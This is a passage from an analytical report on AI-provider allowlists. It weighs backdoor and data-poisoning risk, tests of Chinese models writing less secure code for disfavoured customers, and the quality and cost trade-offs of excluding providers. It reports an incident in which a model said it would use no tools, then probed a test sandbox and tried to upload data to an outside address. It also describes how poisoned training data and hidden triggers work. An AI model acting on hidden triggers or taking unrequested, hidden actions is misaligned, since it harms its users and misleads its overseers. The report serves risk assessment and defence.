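Cursor, which programmers use, and Harvey, which lawyers use, both built on Moonshot's models and trained them with Fireworks. A backdoor from either supplier could reach both groups of users. Such overlaps may be common. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) cites research finding that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base. Luria's company has an interest in the subject because it sells modified versions of Chinese models.

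Allowlists can lead many organisations to depend on the same trusted provider. Imagine 100 banks and ten equally good providers, each with an independent 1% chance of releasing a poisoned model. If every bank picks the same provider, there is a 1% chance that all 100 have a poisoned model. If the banks are spread evenly across the providers, there is almost a 10% chance that at least ten banks have one, but practically no chance that all of them do. Each bank's risk is 1% either way, so none has much reason to choose a less popular provider, although a regulator might well prefer that some did.

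An individual organisation can still gain from using two unrelated models. If one model writes the code and another reviews it, the second may catch malicious code that a backdoor causes the first to write. This works best if the two have different base models and neither was trained on the other's outputs, which is one practical reason to find out where they came from.

### Models with published data and code

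A few providers make fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus, a similarly open model, in 2025.

A bank considering a model with published training data can search that data for its own name and read the results, which it can't do by scanning the finished weights. If the poisoned examples name the bank, it has a good chance of finding them. If someone later reports strange behaviour, researchers can look for the documents that caused it and test earlier versions of the model to find out when it appeared. An employee who plants a backdoor in the published data also leaves evidence that outsiders can find.

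Searching published training data for poison works only if the buyer knows roughly what to look for, and a few hundred documents are easy to miss among billions. The trigger could be a date or a type of request, with no unusual word to search for. Publishing the data also helps attackers, who can study which websites the provider collects and what its filters let through. Even fully open models may be trained on text generated by other companies' models, though the buyer can at least see that text.

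A dishonest provider could also publish clean data and train on something else. An auditor could check for this by retraining the model from one published intermediate version and seeing whether the published data produces the next. But if there were 1,000 intervals between published versions and the provider put all its poisoned documents into one, an auditor who repeated ten at random would have only a 1% chance of including it. Repeated runs also seldom match the original exactly, so the effect of a small amount of poison might pass for ordinary variation.

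Auditing the random numbers used in training takes less computation than repeating the training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that remain undetectable even when the weights are inspected. These backdoors depend on the provider secretly skewing the random numbers. A provider could instead derive the numbers by a published rule from a public event it doesn't control, such as a future lottery draw. Anyone could then recompute the starting weights on an ordinary computer.

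## Whether models from distrusted providers behave worse

Western organisations that exclude providers usually exclude Chinese ones, so several companies have tested whether Chinese models treat customers differently depending on how the Chinese government views them. Some of the models seem to write less secure code for certain customers, but the differences are smaller and less certain than reported in headlines. None of the tests shows that a provider planted a backdoor.

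### Political censorship

The best evidence of a difference concerns censorship. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) summarises a *PNAS Nexus* paper on how models developed in China and elsewhere answered 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this language gap was smaller than the gap between Chinese and other models.

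The company Interpretic AI asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B the same questions in Chinese and counted censored answers to 98 of the 113 politically sensitive ones. Interpretic publishes an uncensored version of the model, so it benefits from a high figure. It doesn't say which model judged the answers or whether anyone checked a sample by hand.

The likely cause of this censorship is a set of Chinese rules that, since August 2023, have barred public AI services in mainland China from generating content that incites subversion of state power. Buyers can detect this kind of censorship by asking political questions, and many uses of a model don't involve politics. The censorship would matter more if the same training, or something hidden alongside it, also made the model worse at other tasks.

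### Weaker code for some customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a search for such an effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The company, which sells security software, ran the weights itself, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the phrase describing the customer in the standing instructions. It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions. A second language model then scored the code for vulnerabilities.

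The model's code was vulnerable in 19% of answers when the prompt described no customer, and in 27.2% (68 of 250) when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, the model responded to a prompt about Uyghurs by building a complete web application with a sign-up form and an administrators' page. The application had no login check, so anyone could open the administrators' page and see the users' data.

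A person checked 85 of the second model's scores and found that it had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its errors need not have created the gap. If it misjudged a share *e* of the answers whoever the customer was, then

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap,

so errors of 9% would make a real gap look slightly smaller. The errors could mislead only if they were more common for some customers, for example because the word "Tibet" in the code influenced the second model too.

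*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by the researcher known online as gersonkroiz, describes four approaches to reproducing the result, none of which showed a noticeable effect from two of CrowdStrike's triggers. The closest replication used 20 tasks and collected 100 answers per customer. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test of that size would find a significant difference only a little over a quarter of the time. That replication also rated about 85% of the code vulnerable with no trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The team had no security background and lacked some details of CrowdStrike's method.

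Two of the other attempts are harder to dismiss because they didn't use a language model to judge the code. In one, the trigger words did not make DeepSeek-R1 worse at ordinary programming problems. In the other, an automated analysis of code generated from 282 test prompts found no noticeable difference in security.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (May 2026) reports a wider comparison, with more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions said the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by no more than 20%, Kimi K2.5's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18%.

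Booz Allen recommends barring Chinese models from US government systems and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology work, and that Kimi K2.5, the base model of Cursor's Composer 2, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models. Excluding every Chinese model to get safer code would therefore have ruled out the model that did best on this test.

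The 130% is hard to interpret. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* reports 3,389 runs, but the company scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, that would be seven or eight answers for each combination. Neither document gives a margin of error or the number of answers behind the 130%. With so few answers, one or two very bad ones could account for much of the rise.

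Refusals could also distort the comparison. If a model refused the harder tasks for one customer and the easier ones for another, its average scores would differ even if its code for any given task was equally secure for both.

### How certain the gaps are

Hirundo, the company behind Luria's article, used a stricter test. It had Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, where users could sign up, log in and store a secret, changing only the description of the customer. Hirundo then used BaxBench, a public benchmark, to run and attack each finished app, and counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked. This avoids relying on another model to assess the code.

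According to Luria, apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the shares as 70% and 59%, a difference of about 11 percentage points. With 190 apps for each customer, these shares fit 133 and 112 hackable apps, a difference of 21 apps, or 19%.

For two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* apps, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

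*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 20.6 points, so the true gap could be trivial or nearly twice the reported 11 points. If the customer's nationality made no difference, about 2.4% of such experiments would still show a gap of 11 points or more in either direction.

Hirundo also reports that nearly 47% of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about 37% for neutral customers. The vulnerable apps checked that the user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user. It also reports that when the instructions asked for secure code, 74% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral customers. Based on the rounded figures, gaps this large would arise by chance about 1.8% and 2.5% of the time, respectively.

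All three are below the customary 5%, but with enough comparisons a few such gaps will appear by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For three comparisons the threshold is 1.7%, and all three gaps narrowly miss it.

Hirundo could have chosen from more than three comparisons, since four kinds of customer and two measures of failure allow 12, even without the security instruction. Its headline results compare the US contractor with the Chinese contractor on one measure, and the Hong Kong group with neutral customers on the other. If the 12 comparisons were independent and the customer never mattered, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 5%. In Hirundo's favour, all three gaps are in the direction predicted in the earlier reports, which is less likely to be luck than one such gap would be.

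*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that Hirundo picked the task with the clearest gap in a sample of 11. This selection makes the result a poor guide to other tasks, though it doesn't bias the comparison if the later apps were all new.

CrowdStrike's Tibet figure has a similar weakness. Taken alone, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike tried 120 versions of the instructions besides the plain one, and about six of those would pass the 5% threshold by chance, half of them in the direction of weaker code. Correcting for 120 comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.04%. The pattern among the significant results is more persuasive, because several involve groups and places the Chinese government regards as sensitive. However, CrowdStrike published only examples, so readers can't tell how consistent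 this pattern is.

An outside repeat of Hirundo's test would be more useful than further argument over its statistics. If the true gap is 11 points, a test with 190 apps per customer would find a significant difference only about 62% of the time. Using about 290 apps per customer would raise this to 80%. *Measurements of censorship* had found no outside replication by 1 November, although Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the findings.

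The high failure rate for every customer may matter more to a buyer than the gap between customers. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half of the apps failed even in the best case, so anyone using Qwen3-Coder needs other safeguards. Ordinary code scanning may not be enough. When run on 1,840 of Hirundo's apps, a scanner with one published set of rules flagged two, while BaxBench's attacks succeeded against 1,144.

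### Whether Western models do the same

Almost any change to a model's instructions can change the code it writes, so a difference in the code that customers get may have nothing to do with China. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) collected more than 35,000 programs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They described the user in 18 ways, varying nationality, gender and experience, none of which was relevant to the tasks. On average, these descriptions lowered Gemini's share of correct solutions by 1.5 percentage points, while every one of them raised GPT-OSS's accuracy, by 3.4% to 5.7%.

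Even an irrelevant customer description can improve or worsen a model's output, so a prompt that mentions no customer is a poor baseline. CrowdStrike's 19% and Booz Allen's 130% both rely on such a baseline. Hirundo's comparison of two defence contractors is better matched because only the nationality changes.

Gupta and colleagues found no systematic effect on security, which is weak evidence that the security gaps in Chinese models are more than ordinary variation. But the tasks were self-contained programming puzzles, which offer few chances to leave out a login check, and the descriptions were of individual developers, not defence contractors or banned movements. Claude's result in Booz Allen's test is a closer comparison but covers only one Western model. CrowdStrike also tested Western models, but gives no figures for how the trigger words affected the security of those models' code.

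Setting aside who the code is for, Chinese models are not clearly worse at writing secure code. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) ranks 11 models by how often they wrote secure code when the prompt didn't mention security. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with 68%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max came last with 50%. Two other Chinese models, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5, scored higher than several Western models. Six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%, so Qwen was only narrowly last.

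Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing insecure code, so it has a reason to emphasise how poorly all the models did, but no obvious reason to favour models from either country. Its ranking cannot show whether a model has a trigger, because the test did not vary the customer. Still, Kimi did comparatively well and Qwen badly in both Veracode's and Booz Allen's tests, which used different versions of each model, so a buyer may learn more from a provider's record than from its country.

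### Backdoor, side effect or ordinary variation

If a repeat of Hirundo's test confirmed that Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for American contractors, the cause could be deliberate training by Alibaba, an unintended side effect of political training, or an accident of wording like those Gupta and colleagues found. Customers would receive the same weak code in each case, but only deliberate training would be a reason to expect other, better-hidden behaviour from Alibaba.

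CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that the insecure code results from a form of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour more widely. A model that has learned to associate Falun Gong with bad things may behave badly when the name appears, for example by writing careless code in a programming task.

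There is good evidence that political training affects how models respond to programming requests. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the program in detail in its written reasoning. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against military work in its reasoning and then did the work anyway. The code had more flaws than usual, including six references to software packages that don't exist.

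In Booz Allen's tests, the model that refused most often did not show the largest gap in code quality, which suggests that political training may not be the whole explanation. When asked for tools that would help US agencies with subjects sensitive to China, MiniMax refused 80% of the time, Qwen3-Coder 54%, Kimi 32% and DeepSeek 8%. Yet MiniMax's code changed far less than Qwen's when it was for a US agency, and Kimi's score didn't change. Four models are too few to be conclusive, and the refusal data may be unreliable, because the Booz Allen appendix also states that every Chinese model refused the China-related version in all cases, which contradicts DeepSeek's 8%.

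Luria's more direct argument is that the gap between the two contractors shrank from 11 points to 1 after Hirundo removed the political behaviour from a copy of Qwen3-Coder. Luria takes this as proof that the fault lies in the weights, but any real difference had to come from the weights anyway, because Hirundo ran the model itself. It is less clear whether political training put it there. With this many apps, a 10-point change in the gap would occur by chance about one time in six, and the altered model still showed a significant gap between the US contractor and neutral customers.

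The gaps are small, which is evidence against a planted backdoor. The poisoned agents in *SilentCall* leaked credentials almost every time the trigger appeared and almost never otherwise, whereas Hirundo's figures are 70% and 59%. A saboteur would gain little by making a few more apps hackable when most already were. Some of the flaws were also easy to notice. DeepSeek-R1's code for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, which would prompt a programmer to look at it closely. However, an attacker might choose a small effect because it is easy to deny.

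Booz Allen writes that it has no proof of deliberate flaws and saw no model insert a backdoor. Hirundo acknowledges in an appendix that it cannot determine from its study whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Luria's article nevertheless describes the two earlier reports as "early evidence of backdoors".

Better experiments could narrow down the explanation. If the effect is an accident of wording, it should shrink or reverse when testers rephrase the instructions and use new tasks. Testers could also measure the security of code written for groups that almost everyone disapproves of. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included the Islamic State among the customers in their tests, but neither gives a security figure for it. If the code written for it were as weak as the code for Tibet or the Uyghurs, the model would probably be reacting to disapproval in general, not to China's opponents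 in particular.

The SpeechMap project found that Qwen3 models censored political answers most thoroughly in Chinese, somewhat less in English and only sometimes in Finnish. If weaker code is a side effect of the censorship, the gap in code quality should probably shrink when the whole request is in Finnish. Testers could also compare a model with earlier versions, if the provider has released them, to see whether the gap appeared during political training.

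The pattern of flaws would also help distinguish sabotage from accident. Someone planting a backdoor would probably want the same exploitable weakness each time in code that otherwise worked well. A general decline, with more apps that don't run, would look more like a side effect. Even a consistent weakness would not prove intent, because training can produce one by accident. Proof would probably have to come from the training data, internal documents or someone who took part.

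### The nearest thing to a confirmed case

There is still no confirmed public case of a major provider poisoning its own release. The strongest suspicion since Semgrep's July 2026 assessment arose that October, when the Canadian company Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere also develops models, so it competes with Alibaba.

Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. Although the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, it went on to look through a temporary folder, search for file-transfer programs and look up the network configuration. Its next command was an attempt to send a few characters of test text to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Cohere's test environment had no route to the internet, so nothing got out.

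Cohere said it could not tell whether this was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers thought it was more likely left over from training. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote an ordinary detection rule. A backdoor triggered by that prompt would probably have activated again, although one that acted at random might not have. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, by which time people had downloaded the model more than three million times.

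The security company Check Point then replayed the recorded command 64 times, stopping just before the destination and letting the model fill it in. The model produced 52 different addresses, some invalid. Data thieves need the data to reach an address they control, so this variation makes a planted destination less likely. But Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the replays began after the model had started the command. They therefore don't show why it tried to upload a file or how often it would do so in a fresh task.

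Wes recommends against giving the model broad autonomy until someone has investigated further. That seems reasonable whichever explanation is right, because an agent that uploads files without being asked is unsafe even if its provider is honest.

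## What the policy costs in quality, price and choice

In late 2026, an allowlist usually doesn't reduce the quality of the models available to a Western organisation that can use hosted ones, because American companies sell the most capable hosted models. An organisation that has to run the weights itself may well have to use a weaker model, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

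### The quality cost for a particular buyer

Comparing the best available model with the best permitted one is useful only if the buyer could actually use both. Let *D* be the models that meet the buyer's practical requirements and fit its budget. The quality cost is then

max *q* over *A* ∩ *D* − max *q* over *T* ∩ *D*,

where *q* is again the score on the buyer's own task. *A* ∩ *D* is every model the buyer could use, and *T* ∩ *D* is the subset from trusted providers.

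The requirements can matter more than the allowlist. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. Its table from May 2026 includes these models:

| Model | Provider | Weights | Released | Score (likely range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, US | Closed | April 2026 | 158.2 (155.4–165.8) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | Open | April 2026 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) |
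| Qwen3.5 35B, hosted version | Alibaba, China | Open | February 2026 | 144.9 (141.0–151.4) |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | Open | August 2025 | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) |

Suppose a buyer trusts only American providers, and these scores predict performance on its task. If it can use hosted models, the policy loses it no points, because the best model, GPT-5.5, is American. If it must run the weights on its own machines and can afford plenty of them, it has to use gpt-oss-120b instead of Kimi K2.6 and loses 10.8 points, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

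Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters and won't fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The Qwen model and gpt-oss-120b both fit, so for a buyer with that hardware the loss falls to 4.1 points. The likely ranges of the two models' scores overlap, so the real difference could be close to zero.

### Why public rankings only approximate it

Public rankings test models on tasks that may differ from the ones a buyer needs done. Artificial Analysis' *AIトレンド* lists ten tests behind the company's current index, including command-line work, research problems in physics and recall of facts. The models might rank in a different order if a hospital tested them on writing discharge letters.

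Developers can also tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight whose questions are private. Open models trailed the best closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. Some of that difference may come from how the private tests are run. The paper notes that people with private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosts, to keep the questions from the developer, and a host may serve a model badly.

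Providers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

The gap between American and Chinese models can look smaller or larger depending on whether it is measured in test scores or in months. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That month CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models. These findings could both be right, because a small difference in score amounts to many months if top scores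 rise slowly.

A buyer can estimate the policy's effect on quality by testing the models itself, but a small test tends to overstate the loss. Suppose there are 20 equally good models, five of them permitted, and each answers 80% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 200 questions, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the errors are independent, the top score among all 20 will be about two points higher on average than the top score among the permitted five, so the policy will seem to reduce quality even though the models are equally good. The buyer can avoid this by using one set of questions to pick the best model from each group and a fresh set to compare the two.

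### Buyers who can use hosted models

Epoch AI reports that every frontier model (the most capable of its day) since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

A buyer who can afford the best American model gives up little or no quality by excluding Chinese ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8, its flagship until June, and votes are a limited measure of quality. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

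K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, and the difference had been larger a few months earlier. Moonshot launched Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 at $0.60 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, while Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6 the following month. At those prices, a company that summarises 250,000 support cases a day would pay about $600 a day for Kimi and $5,000 for Opus, if each case took 3,000 tokens of reading and 200 of writing.

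Few companies would need Opus for that job, though, so the fair comparison is with a cheaper American model. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The allowlist would therefore have saved money on some tasks and cost up to about twice as much on others. Such comparisons go out of date quickly. In 2025 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost as well as performance.

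The larger loss for this buyer may be control. The buyer can't keep a hosted model running after the provider retires it, can't modify the weights beyond whatever fine-tuning the provider sells, and has to send its data off its own machines. The allowlist causes these losses only for a company that would otherwise have downloaded Kimi, not for one that would have used a hosted model anyway.

### Buyers who must run open weights

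Some organisations need the weights on their own machines, perhaps because the law restricts where their data can go or because a site has no internet connection. Most published comparisons measure how far open models trail closed ones, which is the quality these organisations give up by needing the weights. The policy's effect on quality is the additional gap between the best open-weight model and the best one the policy permits.

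Requiring open weights causes a moderate loss of quality that depends on the skill. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) gave the best two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 points on its index, against 60 for GPT-5.5. Using the same index, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put the best open model 3.4 months behind. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months. More recent results on particular skills show longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in visual reasoning, published in September, and of six to seven months in hacking, published in October.

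The policy adds to this loss if it rules out Chinese providers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees said in their joint report of November 2026 that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

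Kimi K2.6 scored 10.8 points more than gpt-oss-120b, which gives some idea of the size of the gap that a rank doesn't, but the two models differ in age as well as provider. Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters a few days before gpt-oss-120b, and it scored 145.8, 5 points more than gpt-oss-120b. So the other 5.8 points, a little over half the gap, reflect eight months of progress. An American release as recent as Kimi K2.6 would probably have narrowed the gap. Google released Gemma 4 31B that April, but Epoch AI's table gives no score for it.

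Buyers who accept only European or fully open models have fewer top models to choose from. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 and said it entered Arena's ranking sixth among open models. The Allen Institute for AI had released Olmo 3 a few weeks earlier and said the 32-billion-parameter version narrowed the gap with Qwen3-32B, then seven months old. A buyer who insisted on published training data was therefore more than half a year behind the Chinese models of the same size, and further behind the largest ones.

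Hardware limits narrow these differences in practice. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and holding them requires at least 18 of the 80-gigabyte processors. Many organisations that want to run their own model couldn't use K3 even if their policy allowed it.

Licences don't clearly favour Chinese or Western models. Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral Large 3 all carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot requires products that use Kimi K2.5 to display its name prominently if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence for Llama, and its terms for Llama 4 exclude companies based in the European Union. An EU company that ruled out Chinese models could therefore also lack the right to use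 a leading American one.

### What a lag costs in money

A lag can be turned into a price. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If permitted providers offer each combination of score and price *L* years later than excluded ones, the buyer pays

13^*L*

times as much for the same score. Six months' lag means paying about 3.6 times as much, since 13^0.5 ≈ 3.6. Four months gives about 2.4 times and eight months about 5.5.

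This conversion is rough because the 13-fold figure is an average and published lags usually compare the most capable models, not the cheapest models that reach a given score. A provider can be behind on capability and still be competitive on price. DeepSeek V4, for example, trailed the American frontier by eight months, so the formula would make it 5.5 times as expensive as an American equivalent, but CAISI found it cheaper on most tests.

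The price multiple also matters less than how much a company spends on models. At 3.6 times the price, a company that would otherwise spend $1,000 a month pays another $2,600. One that would otherwise spend $1 million a month pays another $2.6 million, which might justify hiring a team to test and contain a model the policy excludes.

### Buyers who need a small model to fine-tune

A company that wants to sort emails or pull figures out of invoices can often fine-tune a small model and run it cheaply. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for roughly three-quarters of downloads. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 44% of downloads in that range.

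Qwen's advantage is partly its range of sizes. Alibaba released Qwen3 in eight sizes, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, so a developer who finds one too slow or too weak can switch to another that works in much the same way. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, and the smaller, with about 21 billion parameters, is too large for many phones and laptops.

Still, buyers have permitted alternatives at most sizes. In Lambert and Brand's count from May 2026, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was the most downloaded model between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the smaller gpt-oss was the most downloaded between 10 and 50 billion. Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 came third in the smallest class. Buyers who want a fully open model have fewer popular options. Pythia and SmolLM2 made the top ten in the smallest class, but no fully open model did in any larger class.

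Downloads don't measure quality, and some of the most downloaded models are old, such as Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that by August no model released in 2026 had reached the hub's 25 most downloaded. Models may be popular simply because people already know how to use them.

This buyer cares about the score after fine-tuning. The policy's quality loss is therefore the difference between the best score among all usable models and the best among permitted ones, after each has been trained on the buyer's data. Hugging Face (2026) observes that fine-tuning often quickly narrows the difference between small models and frontier ones, and it may do the same between two small models. To use invented numbers, if a Qwen model led a Gemma model by 78% to 70% before fine-tuning and by 91% to 89% afterwards, the loss would fall from eight points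 to two. Fine-tuning small models is cheap enough for a buyer to try several and measure the difference.

A model that ranks lower overall can be better in a particular language. Alibaba lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3, and Google lists more than 140 languages for Gemma 3. The Swiss universities behind Apertus trained it on more than 1,000, including Romansh. OpenAI trained gpt-oss mostly on English. These counts don't show how well a model writes any of the languages, but a Swiss canton that needs Romansh might find that the best small model is a fully open European one. A company working in Thai or Swahili should test whether the overall leader also leads in its language.

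### Why Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor chose Chinese models

The two House committees spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they asked whether American organisations have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The committees largely concluded that organisations do face this choice. According to Smalley's summary of the findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The committees were arguing for an American open-weight programme, so they had a reason to stress the lack of alternatives, but the companies' own accounts broadly fit the findings.

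Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). At that volume, a small difference in price adds up. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, explained the choice by calling Qwen very good, fast and cheap.

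DoorDash told the committees that it had approved 25 Chinese model families and put them to "non-trivial" use, meaning that each had cost it $5,000 or more to run. That is a small sum for a company of its size, so the count is better evidence of wide experimentation than of deep dependence. DoorDash also said it could replace most of these models almost immediately, although replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. It evidently had workable substitutes for most of its uses, but they may not have been as good or as cheap.

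Cursor needed a strong base model that it could train heavily and sell under its own name, which ruled out closed models and small ones. It is the clearest example of a buyer that an American-only allowlist would have left with a weaker model. The allowlist would have affected the quality of Airbnb's summaries less, since many small models can summarise a phone call.

### What the adoption figures count

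People debating how much Western companies would lose by excluding Chinese models often point out that these models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face and 70% of new fine-tuned models. Both figures are genuine, but they measure something narrower than they seem to.

The 41% figure for the Chinese share comes from an article that Hugging Face published in March 2026. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, it covers February 2025 to February 2026, when the American share was 36.5%. The House committees repeated the number in November as the share for "the preceding year", although the period it covers had ended nine months earlier. It is also unclear which downloads were counted. The same Hugging Face article attributes 39% of downloads in 2025 to independent developers. The three shares add up to more than 116%, so the country figures must either leave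 out many independent developers or assign them to countries.

Lambert and Brand tracked models that people had fine-tuned or otherwise adapted from one of the roughly 1,500 models on their list. Of the new adapted models in February 2026, 70% had a Chinese base. They counted an adapted model only if its Hugging Face page named the base and it had more than five downloads. Companies rarely upload their commercial products, and a product whose maker hides the base model, as Cursor did at first, would not be counted. Qwen alone accounted for 69%, so the figure mostly reflects one provider.

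Neither number measures use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers, while an automated test may download a small model every hour. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a more direct measure from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models, so they probably care more about price than most companies do.

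High adoption also doesn't imply a large difference in quality. Lambert and Brand point out that most people who want an open model pick the best one, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. If every developer chose the top model and it was better by one point, it would have 100% of the market, but a ban would leave each developer with a model only one point worse.

### The costs of choosing an excluded provider

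A company that saves money by building on a Chinese model could later lose some of that saving in licence negotiations. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

Neither change would take away a model the buyer has already downloaded, because the copy would keep working and the Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. But the buyer would lose access to later versions, and its copy would fall behind newer models. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, competitors would pay about a thirteenth as much for the same score after 12 months.

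Trusted providers can stop releasing open weights too. Meta, whose Llama models were long the usual American choice, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted service. Alibaba keeps some of its stronger Qwen models closed as well. An organisation that depends on any provider's next open release is relying on a business decision it can't control.

A company that replaces its base model has to train new adapters, because adapters fit only the model they were trained on. It also has to rewrite instructions written for the old model and repeat its tests. DoorDash estimated up to six months for one system, which suggests how long the work can take when other software depends on the model. Cursor may have to do the same work for a model at the centre of its product, because its parent company has said it will explore phasing out Chinese models.

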